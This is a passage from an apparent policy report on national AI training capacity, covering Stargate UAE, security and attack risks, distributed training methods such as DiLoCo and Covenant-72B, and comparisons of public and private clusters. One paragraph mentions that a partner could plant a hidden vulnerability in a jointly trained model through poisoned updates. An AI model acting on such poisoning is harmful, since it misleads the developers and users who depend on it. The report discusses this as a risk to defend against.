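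The smaller loan may matter more for training. At the October program's power use per accelerator, 25 megawatts would run about 8,000 accelerators, equivalent to perhaps 20,000 H100s. With the latest methods, Humain could use them to train a model that matches a year-old frontier model in about a month. Humain has not said it will use them this way, and some of them may belong to the October program.

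### Training or inference

The official descriptions of Stargate UAE mostly concern inference. The Emirati statement promises "low latency inferencing", meaning quick replies to users, and the Commerce Department's statement emphasizes services for the almost half of humanity living within 3,200 kilometers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. Such services benefit from being near their users because each reply must travel to them, but distance matters very little for a training run, which can take place wherever there is power.

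OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* is less specific. It describes the wider Stargate program as building "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", which could include training. The partners have not ruled training out. Their choice of purpose is a business decision that they could reverse later without rebuilding the site, because GB300s are as suitable for training as for inference and OpenAI could switch a block of them from one to the other.

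The benefits OpenAI describes for the Emirates also come from using models, and none of them requires Emirati engineers to train one. They include nationwide access to ChatGPT and help applying OpenAI's tools to government, energy, health care, education and transport. In November 2026 OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*), and these don't require Emirati engineers to train a model either.

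There is too little public information about the Saudi site with xAI to judge how it will be used. A 500-megawatt data center would be big enough for either use.

### What the security conditions allow

American officials worry mainly about who uses the chips. In return for access to them, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China. The two governments also promised strict checks on customers' identities. In February 2026 G42 went further and offered to track its chips cryptographically and verify their end users. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, an American official, as saying this could give American policymakers "total transparency" about who uses G42's clusters. If the system works as Helberg described, G42 could hardly rent a large block of chips to a Chinese company unnoticed. Since November 2026, American rules have also required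 a license for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The conditions limit domestic users less. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists those who can receive advanced chips without a license: Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It sets no limit on the size of model they may train. But the approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or agencies' contractors and grantees. A national laboratory that depends on government grants might therefore need its own approval to receive chips, or need to rent computing time from G42.

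An Emirati ministry that wants to train a large model can thus buy its own accelerators more simply than it can negotiate for part of Stargate UAE. Abu Dhabi's government cloud is already under Emirati control in a way that Stargate UAE will not be.

### What the host gains

Supporters of hosting expect it to build local skills. There is some evidence of this in construction, because Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that built the first two buildings, is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, another emirate. But OpenAI and Oracle will run the Abu Dhabi cluster, so their staff will gain most of the experience of keeping 100,000 accelerators working together. MBZUAI learned to pretrain models before the campus opened, so hosting cannot explain its success. The campus could still build local training skills if local engineers join the operators' teams and later move to Emirati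 projects.

Bargaining power is a stronger argument. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the United States and the Gulf will depend on each other unequally, with the United States relying on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relying on American technology. The July rule suggests that the Emirates have used their position well. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, judge that Washington relaxed its controls significantly and that what it got in return is unclear. Gulf funds have also reportedly discussed joining an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion. Shares might give them some influence over the company, but no access to its model weights.

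The dependence also gives the United States leverage over the host. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that because only the United States can supply high-end chips at scale, it should demand concessions and direct Gulf capital toward American priorities. Washington had some success with this from the start, when the Emirates agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers. AI Spectrum India reports that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said the company would match in the United States whatever it built at home. A gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would then come with another in the United States, so the Emirates would be no closer to catching up.

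The last supposed benefit is the option to take over the machine, whose whole first stage could train a model quickly. But OpenAI and Oracle could withdraw their staff and the digital keys to their software as soon as a seizure began. At the failure rate assumed earlier for JUPITER, the new operators would see a job on 100,000 accelerators fail every ten minutes. Using a tenth of the chips would make failures less frequent, but Nvidia would stop supplying parts and support.

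A seizure would also cut off the Emirates' future chip supply and put at risk investments in the United States that the American government values at over $1 trillion. It would make sense only if relations with Washington had already collapsed. A lawful takeover is more likely. If OpenAI needed less capacity than it expected, or left when its lease ended, G42 could use the powered building for its own work, though any chips left there could be several years old.

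For now, Stargate UAE mainly extends American computing capacity abroad. American companies will run the jobs and the US government decides who may receive the chips, while the Emirates supply land, capital and electricity. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). This could change mainly if G42 gave Emirati developers a large block of the cluster for months at a time.

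### Theft, sabotage and attack

The risk of theft gives American developers their own reason to keep their most valuable training at home. A thief could take a model without seizing the data center, since even one as large as Kimi K3 fits on a single portable drive at 4-bit precision. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the accelerators can only compute with decrypted weights, and anyone with long physical access to the machines has more chances to get around the protections.

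This risk applies to inference too, because the operator has to put a copy of the model at the site. Training there would also let an intruder take the company's secret methods, its data and an unreleased model. A cautious company could therefore serve its released models from Abu Dhabi and train their successors in Texas.

Sabotage requires even less access than theft, because someone could stop a training run by damaging the cooling or power supply, without breaking any encryption. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

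Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and in March Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war.

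An attack would do more harm to training than to inference. If a data center that answers users' requests goes down, the operator can send the requests to another one, though replies will be slower. A training run on a tightly coupled cluster stops completely, and the developer can resume it elsewhere only if it has kept a recent copy of the model abroad and has another cluster of similar size free.

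Marks replies in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that data centers are no more vulnerable to missiles than the refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states have long defended. Emirati air defenses intercepted Iranian ballistic missiles, but drones still hit the Amazon sites, and Marks concedes that it matters whether governments protect data centers as well as they protect those facilities. A developer that can train in the United States has little reason to accept the risk of training in the Gulf, even at a well-defended site.

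That could change if a company can't build enough data centers in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to tightening limits on grid capacity, permits and political support for them. If those limits delayed a company's next large cluster by a year or two, it might decide that using a finished one in Abu Dhabi was worth the risk.

The Emirates are reconsidering the design of the campus. According to Reuters' sources, the first phase will go ahead with added protection, while the rest will probably become a network of data centers across the country, some perhaps underground. G42 says that work is progressing as planned. Spreading the sites out would make it harder for an enemy to destroy them all and would hardly affect inference. Frontier-scale training would still be possible, because the first 200 megawatts alone would be enough for it. But a developer using most of the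 5 gigawatts for one run would have to train across several sites at once.

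## Training one model across separate sites

A company that trains across several of its own data centers can lay fiber between them and put the same chips in each. Governments with clusters in different countries would have neither advantage, but they have more reason to train across sites. Alps, Isambard-AI and LUMI would each take roughly a year or longer to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Together they have the computing power of about 20,700 H100s, not far below JUPITER's.

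### Why ordinary training needs one site

In ordinary data-parallel training, the copies of a model combine their adjustments, called gradients, after every batch. A model with 70 billion parameters has about 140 gigabytes of gradients at 16-bit precision. Two sites would need about 11 seconds to exchange them over a 100-gigabit link, which carries 12.5 gigabytes a second. An Apertus training step took nearly six seconds at top speed, so accelerators at both sites would be idle almost two-thirds of the time.

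Home connections are far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train this way at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

### How DiLoCo works

Most attempts to avoid this traffic build on a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. One round goes as follows:

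1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Site i trains on its own share of the data for H steps, with no contact with the others, and ends up with parameters θ_i.
3. Each site sends out its total change, θ − θ_i, and the sites average these changes:

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θ_i), for k sites

4. An outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were one large gradient and uses it to update θ. It has momentum, so it moves further in directions on which successive rounds agree.
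5. All the sites copy the new θ and begin the next round.

If the sites send the 140 gigabytes across the link only once every 500 local steps, total traffic falls by a factor of 500. At six seconds a step, they would train for 50 minutes and then spend 11 seconds on the exchange.

The copies diverge while they train separately, and averaging them only approximates training one model on all the data. In the original experiments, the resulting loss in quality was small. Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next token (lower is better). With eight workers, a 150-million-parameter model reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and number of steps. Ordinary training reached 14.72 when it used that compute for eight times as many steps in sequence, which took eight times as long. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps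 instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

### Sending less and waiting less

DiLoCo still sends the whole update at once, and training stops until it arrives. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into pieces and sends their updates at different times while training continues. It also reduces each value sent to 4 bits. SparseLoCo sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, at 2 bits each. Each site stores what it left out and adds it to later updates, so small changes are delayed rather than lost.

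Other researchers have tried to remove the waiting. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly after each round. Google DeepMind went further in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), where groups of chips, called learners, never wait for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever learners are ready, weights them by how much data each has processed, and sends back the result.

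It is still uncertain how much compression a large run can tolerate. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated long-distance fiber and found that a very small network needed about 5 bits per value when trained to the end. A 70-million-parameter language model tolerated a single bit per value, but only early in training. The few bits that encode the scaling factor shared by each block of 32 values had to arrive intact, because an error rate of one in a million in those factors ruined the language model's run.

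### What the experiments have shown

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, pretrained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 112 H100 GPUs in five countries. The sites alternated between training for about 38 minutes and exchanging 8-bit updates for more than eight minutes. For INTELLECT-2, the company distributed reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. More than 800 nodes generated answers with an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and a smaller group of machines updated the model. INTELLECT-3 is larger but was trained in a single data center, so it is not evidence for distributed training.

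*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run that was truly spread out, which used SparseLoCo to train the model of the same name. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join, and the software combined updates from up to 20 participants per round. Each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the accelerators computed about 94.5% of the time. The paper gives link speeds of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At 500 megabits a second, a participant would need about ten minutes, not 70 seconds, to download everyone else's updates, so the speeds given were probably for each accelerator rather than each group of eight.

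Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in one cluster with nearly twice as much compute. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer data probably helped Covenant-72B, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training across distant sites. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, calls Covenant-72B a model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

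DeepMind's experiments are better controlled. With eight learners, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training on the same trillion tokens. Models of up to 9 billion parameters also matched ordinary training. DeepMind does not say where the learners were in these comparisons. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, eight learners kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop broken machines.

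The experiment closest to a pooled national run had much worse results. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. Its perplexity was 34.7, worse than the 28.2 from the same training on Snellius alone. A run on LUMI and Snellius reached 37.5 and took almost 20 hours instead of under six. Frontier and LUMI dropped out of the three-site run and Snellius finished it alone, which may be why that run did better than the two-site run.

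| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Sites or groups | Training compute | Truly spread out? | Quality against one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 150 million | 280 billion | 8 | 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP | Not stated | Slightly better for the same time |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Yes | No matched run |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Not stated | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes | No matched run; MMLU score no better than guessing |
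| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes | No matched run; near Llama 2 70B |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 8 | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | Not stated | About equal |
| Snellius, LUMI and Frontier | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 3 | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP | Yes | Perplexity 23% higher |

The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Palanciyan and colleagues point out that Photon, an earlier system that reportedly beat ordinary training, took about eight times as many optimizer steps for the same number of tokens. They removed that advantage by matching the number of steps and the amount of data per step. But their settings were far from ideal, since a higher learning rate alone improved the single-site run from 28.2 to 24.5. DeepMind tuned its method carefully and tested larger models, so its results are probably a better guide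 to what an expert team could achieve. A national team's first attempt might look more like the Dutch one.

American government laboratories have worked with larger models, though mostly by adapting existing ones. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson et al., 2026) describes how three nuclear weapons laboratories jointly continued the pretraining of Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. They later used the system on secret data that could not leave its site. Another project fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 accelerators at four supercomputers, and the shared model performed better than every site's own version. These projects are good evidence that large public machines can jointly train a model, but adapting a finished model takes much less compute than pretraining one from scratch.

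Two newer models from related projects did not come from a joint pretraining run. Flower Labs, whose software Palanciyan and colleagues used, released Endeavor 1.0 in September 2026 and reported a score of 92.0% on the science test GPQA. Flower Labs (2026) built the model on open-weight models and does not report training it across sites or say how much compute it used. Flower Labs' *Endeavor*, the documentation for the later Endeavor 1.1, describes the same approach. The other model, from August 2026, came out of a contest on the network that produced Covenant-72B. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants separately trained improved versions of the current best model, and the winner of each comparison became the next starting point. This process did not require combining updates from distant machines. The resulting model scored 75.3% on MMLU with only 8.6 billion parameters.

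### How far it could scale

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pretraining runs over the internet used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of its estimate for the largest models, such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B is within that range and used about 1/210 of the 10^26 FLOP yardstick. The compute used in internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would match frontier models in about five and a half years.

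Epoch AI does not expect training over the internet to catch up with frontier training this decade. It compares the networks used for internet training with the largest volunteer computing project and with Bitcoin, and concludes that they could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. If training also lasted longer, they could support runs 50 to 5,000 times as large as those of 2025. Epoch AI expects finding enough people willing to contribute chips to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Growth in 2026 seems to have been slower than the trend, which would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by December.

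States can gather computing power more easily than volunteers can, and Epoch AI considers this the most important constraint. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, performed about 9 × 10^17 operations a second. A single national cluster of 10,000 H100s at 30% utilization is more than three times as fast. If a few governments agreed to work together, they could therefore organize a much larger distributed run than any volunteers have managed.

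*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities that train over the internet from large companies that connect their own big data centers. The two would pose different problems for inspectors. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

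### A run on Alps, Isambard-AI and LUMI

Suppose that Switzerland, Britain and the European consortium behind LUMI gave one team all three machines. With the same amount of compute, training across more sites produces a worse model. Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a team would need 1.5 times as much to train an equally good model. If this multiple grows smoothly with the number of sites, it is about 1.24 for three and 1.31 for four. DeepMind's later results suggest that it could be smaller. The table assumes 30% utilization everywhere.

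| Machines | Size in H100s | Time to match a year-old frontier model | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | 10,800 | 62 days | 363 days |
| Alps, Isambard-AI and LUMI | 20,700 | 40 days | 234 days |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 28 days | 163 days |
| All four | 44,700 | 19 days | 114 days |

Pooling the three smaller machines would cut a frontier-scale run from a year to under eight months. A run on JUPITER alone would still finish sooner, with one set of engineers and no penalty for training across sites. Governments that can borrow a large machine should therefore do so rather than pool several small ones. Pooling makes more sense when no partner has a large machine, or when even the largest is too slow.

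The link between sites need not slow training much. Each update to a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model is about 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision. Sending one over a 100-gigabit link takes 160 seconds, or 40 seconds at 4 bits per value. Sites that exchanged updates once an hour would lose between 1% and 4% of their time, and less if they kept training during the exchange.

Existing research software is far slower than that. Palanciyan and colleagues' updates were only 1.3 gibibytes, yet each exchange took about 95 seconds. If that time covers both sending and receiving, the rate was about a quarter of a gigabit a second. At that rate, the trillion-parameter exchange would take a day and a half. The team would have to build a much faster system before it started training.

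**Mismatched chips.** Combining LUMI's AMD accelerators with the other machines' Nvidia ones is easier across sites than inside one cluster, because the sites exchange only parameters and each can compute them with its own software. The American laboratories have already combined chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Each site must still hold and train the whole model. For a trillion parameters, that takes about 16 terabytes of accelerator memory before any working space, and all three machines have enough. Labor would be the greater burden, because engineers would have to repeat, on AMD hardware, the repairs that took CSCS months, and then make sure that both versions trained the model in the same way.

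**Unequal speeds.** Alps is more than twice as fast as LUMI. If each site had to process the same amount of data per round, the two faster sites would wait for LUMI and the group would waste about 35% of its computing power. In an early test by Palanciyan and colleagues, the faster site was idle 75% of the time. Giving it five times as much data per step cut this to 8%. They also replaced fixed shares of the data with small blocks assigned temporarily, so a faster site gets its next block sooner. When a site drops out, its unfinished block goes back to the pool. This happened four times in the three-site run, and no data was lost or used twice.

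Carelessly letting fast sites run ahead can also harm the model. In a DeepMind experiment that combined two generations of its own chips, updating the shared model as soon as any one learner was ready cut the average score on image tests from 37.6% to 25.7%. Waiting briefly for more learners raised the score to 37.0% without leaving any chips idle.

Research supercomputers are shared and start jobs from a queue, so three sites will rarely have room at the same time. The American team that used four machines reserved 64 servers on each. Kotevska and colleagues found that, without reservations, waiting in the queues could take longer than the training. Palanciyan and colleagues projected that a job that would take 1.1 days on LUMI and Snellius would take 2.3 days if Snellius was busy for the first 40 hours.

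A months-long run would therefore need every government involved to promise computing time. But a broken promise would disrupt the run less than it would on a single machine. If CSCS took Alps back for two weeks, the other two sites could continue at a little under half the speed. Afterward, Alps could copy the current model and rejoin.

A state in a shared training run could spoil the model with bad updates, by accident or on purpose. The Covenant-72B project accepted updates from strangers, so its software tested a sample of them by checking whether each one made the model better at predicting text. It also compared the improvement on a participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data, to catch anyone who had copied an update instead of doing the work. The software limited the size of each update so that no participant could dominate the average.

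These checks would catch a faulty machine or a lazy partner more easily than a skilled saboteur. An update might plant a hidden vulnerability, as the malicious documents did in the AI Security Institute's experiments, and still pass the test by improving ordinary predictions. Governments could reduce the risk by agreeing on the training data and letting inspectors from each country watch the other sites, but this would require nearly as much trust as sharing a building.

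Secrecy is even harder to maintain, because every site receives the full model after every round. A government that quit halfway could keep the latest version and train it further. Kotevska and colleagues also warn that updates can reveal information about the data used to produce them. Partners could avoid disputes over ownership by agreeing to publish the model, as Covenant AI did. That would suit a civilian research model better than one meant for defense or commercial advantage.

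### Plans for joint training

Proposals for cooperation are more common than plans to share a training run. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that middle powers can preserve some independence by working together. The backers of the planned Nordic-Baltic gigafactory have not committed to training one model across its sites.

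EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of a 27B EURO STACK LLM Using SYNNQ Pulse* is the closest thing to a concrete plan. It proposes to train a 27-billion-parameter model on supercomputers and company-owned accelerators around Europe, partly because some of the data cannot legally leave its owners. The project does not appear to have published a finished model. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which JUPITER alone could supply in under three days.

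Governments wanting an easier start could split reinforcement learning across sites, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2. One site would update an open-weight model while the others generated answers with slightly older copies. In INTELLECT-2, the machines generating answers used about four times as much compute as those doing the updates. Partners could therefore contribute most of the compute without merging separately trained models, and the central site could check their answers before training on them.

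## What the cases show together

No group of governments has yet pooled its machines for a large pretraining run, so a state's training capacity still depends on the individual clusters it can use. The last column of this table shows how many days each cluster would take to perform 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilization if it did nothing else. A single H100 would take about 3.9 million days, so each cluster's time is that number divided by its size in H100-equivalents.

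| Cluster | Accelerators | Owner | Coupling | Main users | Largest known run (FLOP) | Days for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 GH200s | EuroHPC and Germany | One network, in groups of about 1,000 | Scientists, AI companies | No published total | 166 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 GH200s | Public | One network | Scientists, weather forecasters | Apertus 70B (6.7 × 10^24) | 363 |
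| Government cloud, Abu Dhabi | Over 4,000 Blackwells | Abu Dhabi government | Not stated | Public bodies, regulated companies | None known | About 390 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 GH200s | Public | One network | Researchers, start-ups | No confirmed total | 716 |
| LUMI, Finland | About 12,000 AMD chips | Public | One network | Scientists | TildeOpen (3.6 × 10^23) | About 870 |
| MareNostrum 5, Spain | 4,480 H100-class | Public | One network | Scientists | ALIA-40B (2.3 × 10^24) | 871 |
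| Sarvam's award, India | 4,096 H100s | Private data centers | Not stated | Sarvam | Sarvam-105B (7 × 10^23) | 952 |
| A.X K1 cluster, South Korea | 1,536 H200s | Probably rented in part | One cluster | SK Telecom | A.X K1 (2.0 × 10^24) | 2,540 |
| Stargate UAE, first stage | None confirmed; 253,000 H100-equivalents planned | Probably G42 | Unclear | OpenAI | None | 15 |
| Large EU gigafactory | 100,000 H100-equivalents planned | Private consortium | At least 75,000 at one site | Public bodies, cloud customers | None | 39 |

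The figure for JUPITER uses Epoch AI's exact chip count, which is slightly below the rounded 24,000 used in the earlier calculations. The size and probable owner of the Abu Dhabi site come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). MBZUAI's largest run, K2-V2 at 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, has no row because it is unclear which cluster the university used.

### Utilization and newer chips

| Cluster | 20% utilization | 30% | 40% | 30%, with as many GB200s |
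|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 1,074 days | 716 | 537 | 283 |
| Alps | 544 | 363 | 272 | 144 |
| JUPITER | 249 | 166 | 124 | 66 |
| 100,000 H100s | 59 | 39 | 29 | 15 |

Finishing the training run in six months at 30% utilization takes about 21,400 H100-equivalents, and JUPITER has 10% more. At 20% utilization, the requirement rises to 32,000, and JUPITER would finish two months late. The lower rate is realistic for a first attempt, since the Apertus team averaged about 20% including overheads and SK Telecom about 21%.

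New chips would make more difference than better engineering. Replacing each accelerator in Alps with a GB200 would cut its training time to well under six months. In principle, switching to 8-bit arithmetic could help almost as much without new hardware, cutting Alps's time to 181 days. The Apertus team tried this and had to go back to 16-bit. SK Telecom did train A.X K1 at 8-bit precision, according to CNAS, but the training run still reached only a fifth of the chips' 16-bit peak speed.

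Public supercomputers change slowly. TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, reports that its November list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and the same top ten as in June. Commercial AI sites grow much faster. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, 63 times as many as JUPITER. It could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than three days.

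### Clusters in other states

Japan has 44 of the 500 systems on the June 2026 list, second to the United States, which has 162, and Germany has 41 (IPB's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026)). But the main ranking measures scientific arithmetic, so a high count is weak evidence of capacity for AI training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Japan, Germany and Britain had become marginal in AI computing despite their long history in supercomputing.

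SoftBank, a private company, owns CHIE-4, one of Japan's most powerful AI machines. TOP500 ranked it fifth in November 2025, with a speed of 3.3 × 10^18 operations a second. That score must come from a lower-precision benchmark, because even a year later the fastest machine on the main list reached only 2.2 × 10^18. If CHIE-4 could train at its benchmark speed, it would take about 351 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, roughly as long as Alps. Japan is one of the two biggest spenders in CNAS's index, but its projects include a cloud program run by the economy ministry, so some of the money may support capacity that companies own.

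Many national machines are far smaller. Poland's Helios, which CNAS also lists, has 464 accelerators and would take 23 years.

The biggest working clusters outside the United States and China belong to companies. The figures in this table come from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data on individual sites. The table includes an Emirati cluster in the United States for comparison.

| Site | Owner | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^26 FLOP |
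|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waltham Cross, Britain | Google | 133,385 Google TPUs | 123,800 | 32 |
| Batam, Indonesia | Probably Oracle | 33,396 Blackwells | 84,386 | 46 |
| Lake Mariner, New York State | Core42 (UAE) | 28,463 B200s | 71,753 | 54 |
| Øvrebø, Norway | CoreWeave | 20,096 B200s | 50,773 | 77 |
| Melbourne, Australia | Firmus | 18,400 GB300s | 46,488 | 84 |

Google's site north of London has about 23 times the computing power of Isambard-AI. The British government can tax and regulate it, but British researchers have no more claim to it than Google's other customers do.

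An Emirati company owns the chips at Core42's site and the United States has jurisdiction over the building, the reverse of the arrangement at Stargate UAE. The Emirates may therefore already have a company that owns enough compute for a frontier-scale run, but that compute is abroad.

These times may be slightly too short for the B200 sites. Globaia's *The Build-out* explains that H100-equivalents compare chips by their 8-bit speed, which overstates a B200's 16-bit speed by about a tenth. Epoch AI also warns that the buildings at one site may not share a network. That matters little here, since the British, Norwegian and Australian sites each house their chips in one building, and the newest building in Batam could finish the run on its own in about three months. But even a single building can lack a fast enough network, and Epoch AI notes that some clusters do.

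### How many states could finish the run

The next table counts the states outside the United States and China with and without a cluster that could perform 10^26 FLOP within six months at 30% utilization. In the table, a state controls a cluster if public bodies own it and decide who uses it.

| Level of capacity | States | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Controls a working cluster | Germany | 1 |
| Only hosts a company's working cluster | Australia, Britain, Indonesia, Norway | At least 4 |
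| Has only planned or unfinished clusters | Brazil, Canada, Finland, France, India, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan, UAE | About 9 |

Germany may not belong in the top row, because it shares control of JUPITER with EuroHPC, and JUPITER would miss the deadline at 20% utilization. Under stricter assumptions, only the two leading states control a cluster that can meet the deadline.

The number of hosts is a minimum because Epoch AI's site database, which now covers 99 data centers, is still far from complete. Malaysia is probably a fifth host, since Epoch AI tracks two large sites there. Finland may be another, because the cloud company Nebius planned to have up to 60,000 accelerators at a Finnish site by the end of 2025. Some opening dates are estimates. For example, Epoch AI infers from construction progress that the Melbourne site has been running since August 2026.

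The bottom row is the least certain because its entries range from finished buildings to announcements. In Abu Dhabi, the first two buildings have reached the testing stage. Humain's first cluster in Saudi Arabia would have 18,000 GB300s and take 87 days. In Taiwan, the electronics company Foxconn plans a machine with 10,000 Blackwell chips for itself, the chipmaker TSMC and the government's science council. That machine would take about 156 days. For Canada and Brazil, the evidence is a few very large projects that Europe 2031 lists.

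Large projects are often late. In 2025 Epoch AI's cluster table listed five EU gigafactories for the second half of 2026, and none has yet been built. The data center in Ajman, which Epoch AI uses as a guide to progress in Abu Dhabi, is more than a year behind schedule. Designs also change. If the Emirates disperse the Abu Dhabi campus, its later stages may not form one cluster.

Even if companies and governments complete everything in the bottom row, most of these states will host machines they don't control. Public bodies would clearly control the planned machines in Finland and France, and state-linked companies would control those in Saudi Arabia and perhaps the Emirates. Seven other EU countries could host a gigafactory, but at most six of them can win one, and private consortia would own the machines.

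The number of states with enough public compute depends heavily on the target. Matching a year-old frontier model takes about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP with the latest methods, which 3,600 H100-equivalents could perform in six months at 30% utilization. Six states in the main table have a publicly controlled cluster of that size: Britain, Finland, Germany, Spain, Switzerland and the Emirates. The full number is higher because the table omits large public machines in other countries, such as Japan and Italy. At 20% utilization, Finland and Spain no longer qualify, and Britain is almost exactly at the threshold. SK Telecom's 1,536 H200s fall short of even this easier target, since they would need more than a year. A count based on the clusters in the table therefore excludes South Korea, one of the two countries whose models came closest to the frontier.

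### What the cases have in common

Every public machine in the comparison serves many users, and the largest known training runs used only a small part of a year's capacity. At 30% utilization, the larger Apertus model would take 24 days to train on all of Alps. ALIA-40B would take 20 days on all of MareNostrum 5, and TildeOpen would take three days on all of LUMI.

A.X K1 is the exception. At the same utilization, training it would occupy SK Telecom's whole cluster for 51 days, and the actual run took 73. The cluster was one of the smallest in the comparison, but SK Telecom used it for a single model until the run finished.

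American companies designed all the accelerators, including those in LUMI and Google's British data center. SK Telecom's consortium includes Rebellions, a Korean AI chip designer, but it pretrained A.X K1 on Nvidia chips. A local chip designer has not yet given South Korea a domestic alternative for large training runs.

### Why some states came closer

The models with the best claim to be near the frontier are MBZUAI's K2-Horizon and the Korean start-up Motif's Motif 3. The size of the national machine does not explain their lead. K2-Horizon's pretraining took less than a third of the compute used for the larger Apertus model, and Motif had 768 B200s, fewer accelerators than any public machine in the main table. Later release does not explain it either, because Apertus 1.5 came out after both.

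Owning the chips seems to matter less than how long one team can keep them. SK Telecom probably rented some of the chips for A.X K1 but could still use them without interruption, while the Apertus team had to give way to other users of a public machine. But guaranteed access alone is not enough, since Sarvam's largest early model needed only about a week of its six-month award.

Differences in ambition explain more. South Korea's ministry wanted models close to the world's best and eliminated the weakest teams. The Swiss team prioritized openness, data rules and language coverage, and Britain has never specified how capable a national model should be. The Korean teams and MBZUAI also relied heavily on synthetic text.

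An established AI industry helped South Korea, but it cannot be essential, because MBZUAI is a university. MBZUAI and the Korean companies all have teams that stay together and train one model after another. MBZUAI pretrained K2-V2 and K2-Horizon within about a year, and SK Telecom and Upstage each released two large models within eight months. The Swiss team has this continuity too and improved Apertus considerably, so a team probably needs both experience and the goal of matching the leaders.

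With so few cases, these explanations are hard to separate. South Korea and the Emirates both had strong ambitions, experienced teams and synthetic data, so their success does not show which mattered most. Germany would be a better test of how much compute matters, because JUPITER is the only public cluster that clears the six-month line. But no team appears to have used most of it for a single language model so far.

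## American chip licenses and legal compute thresholds

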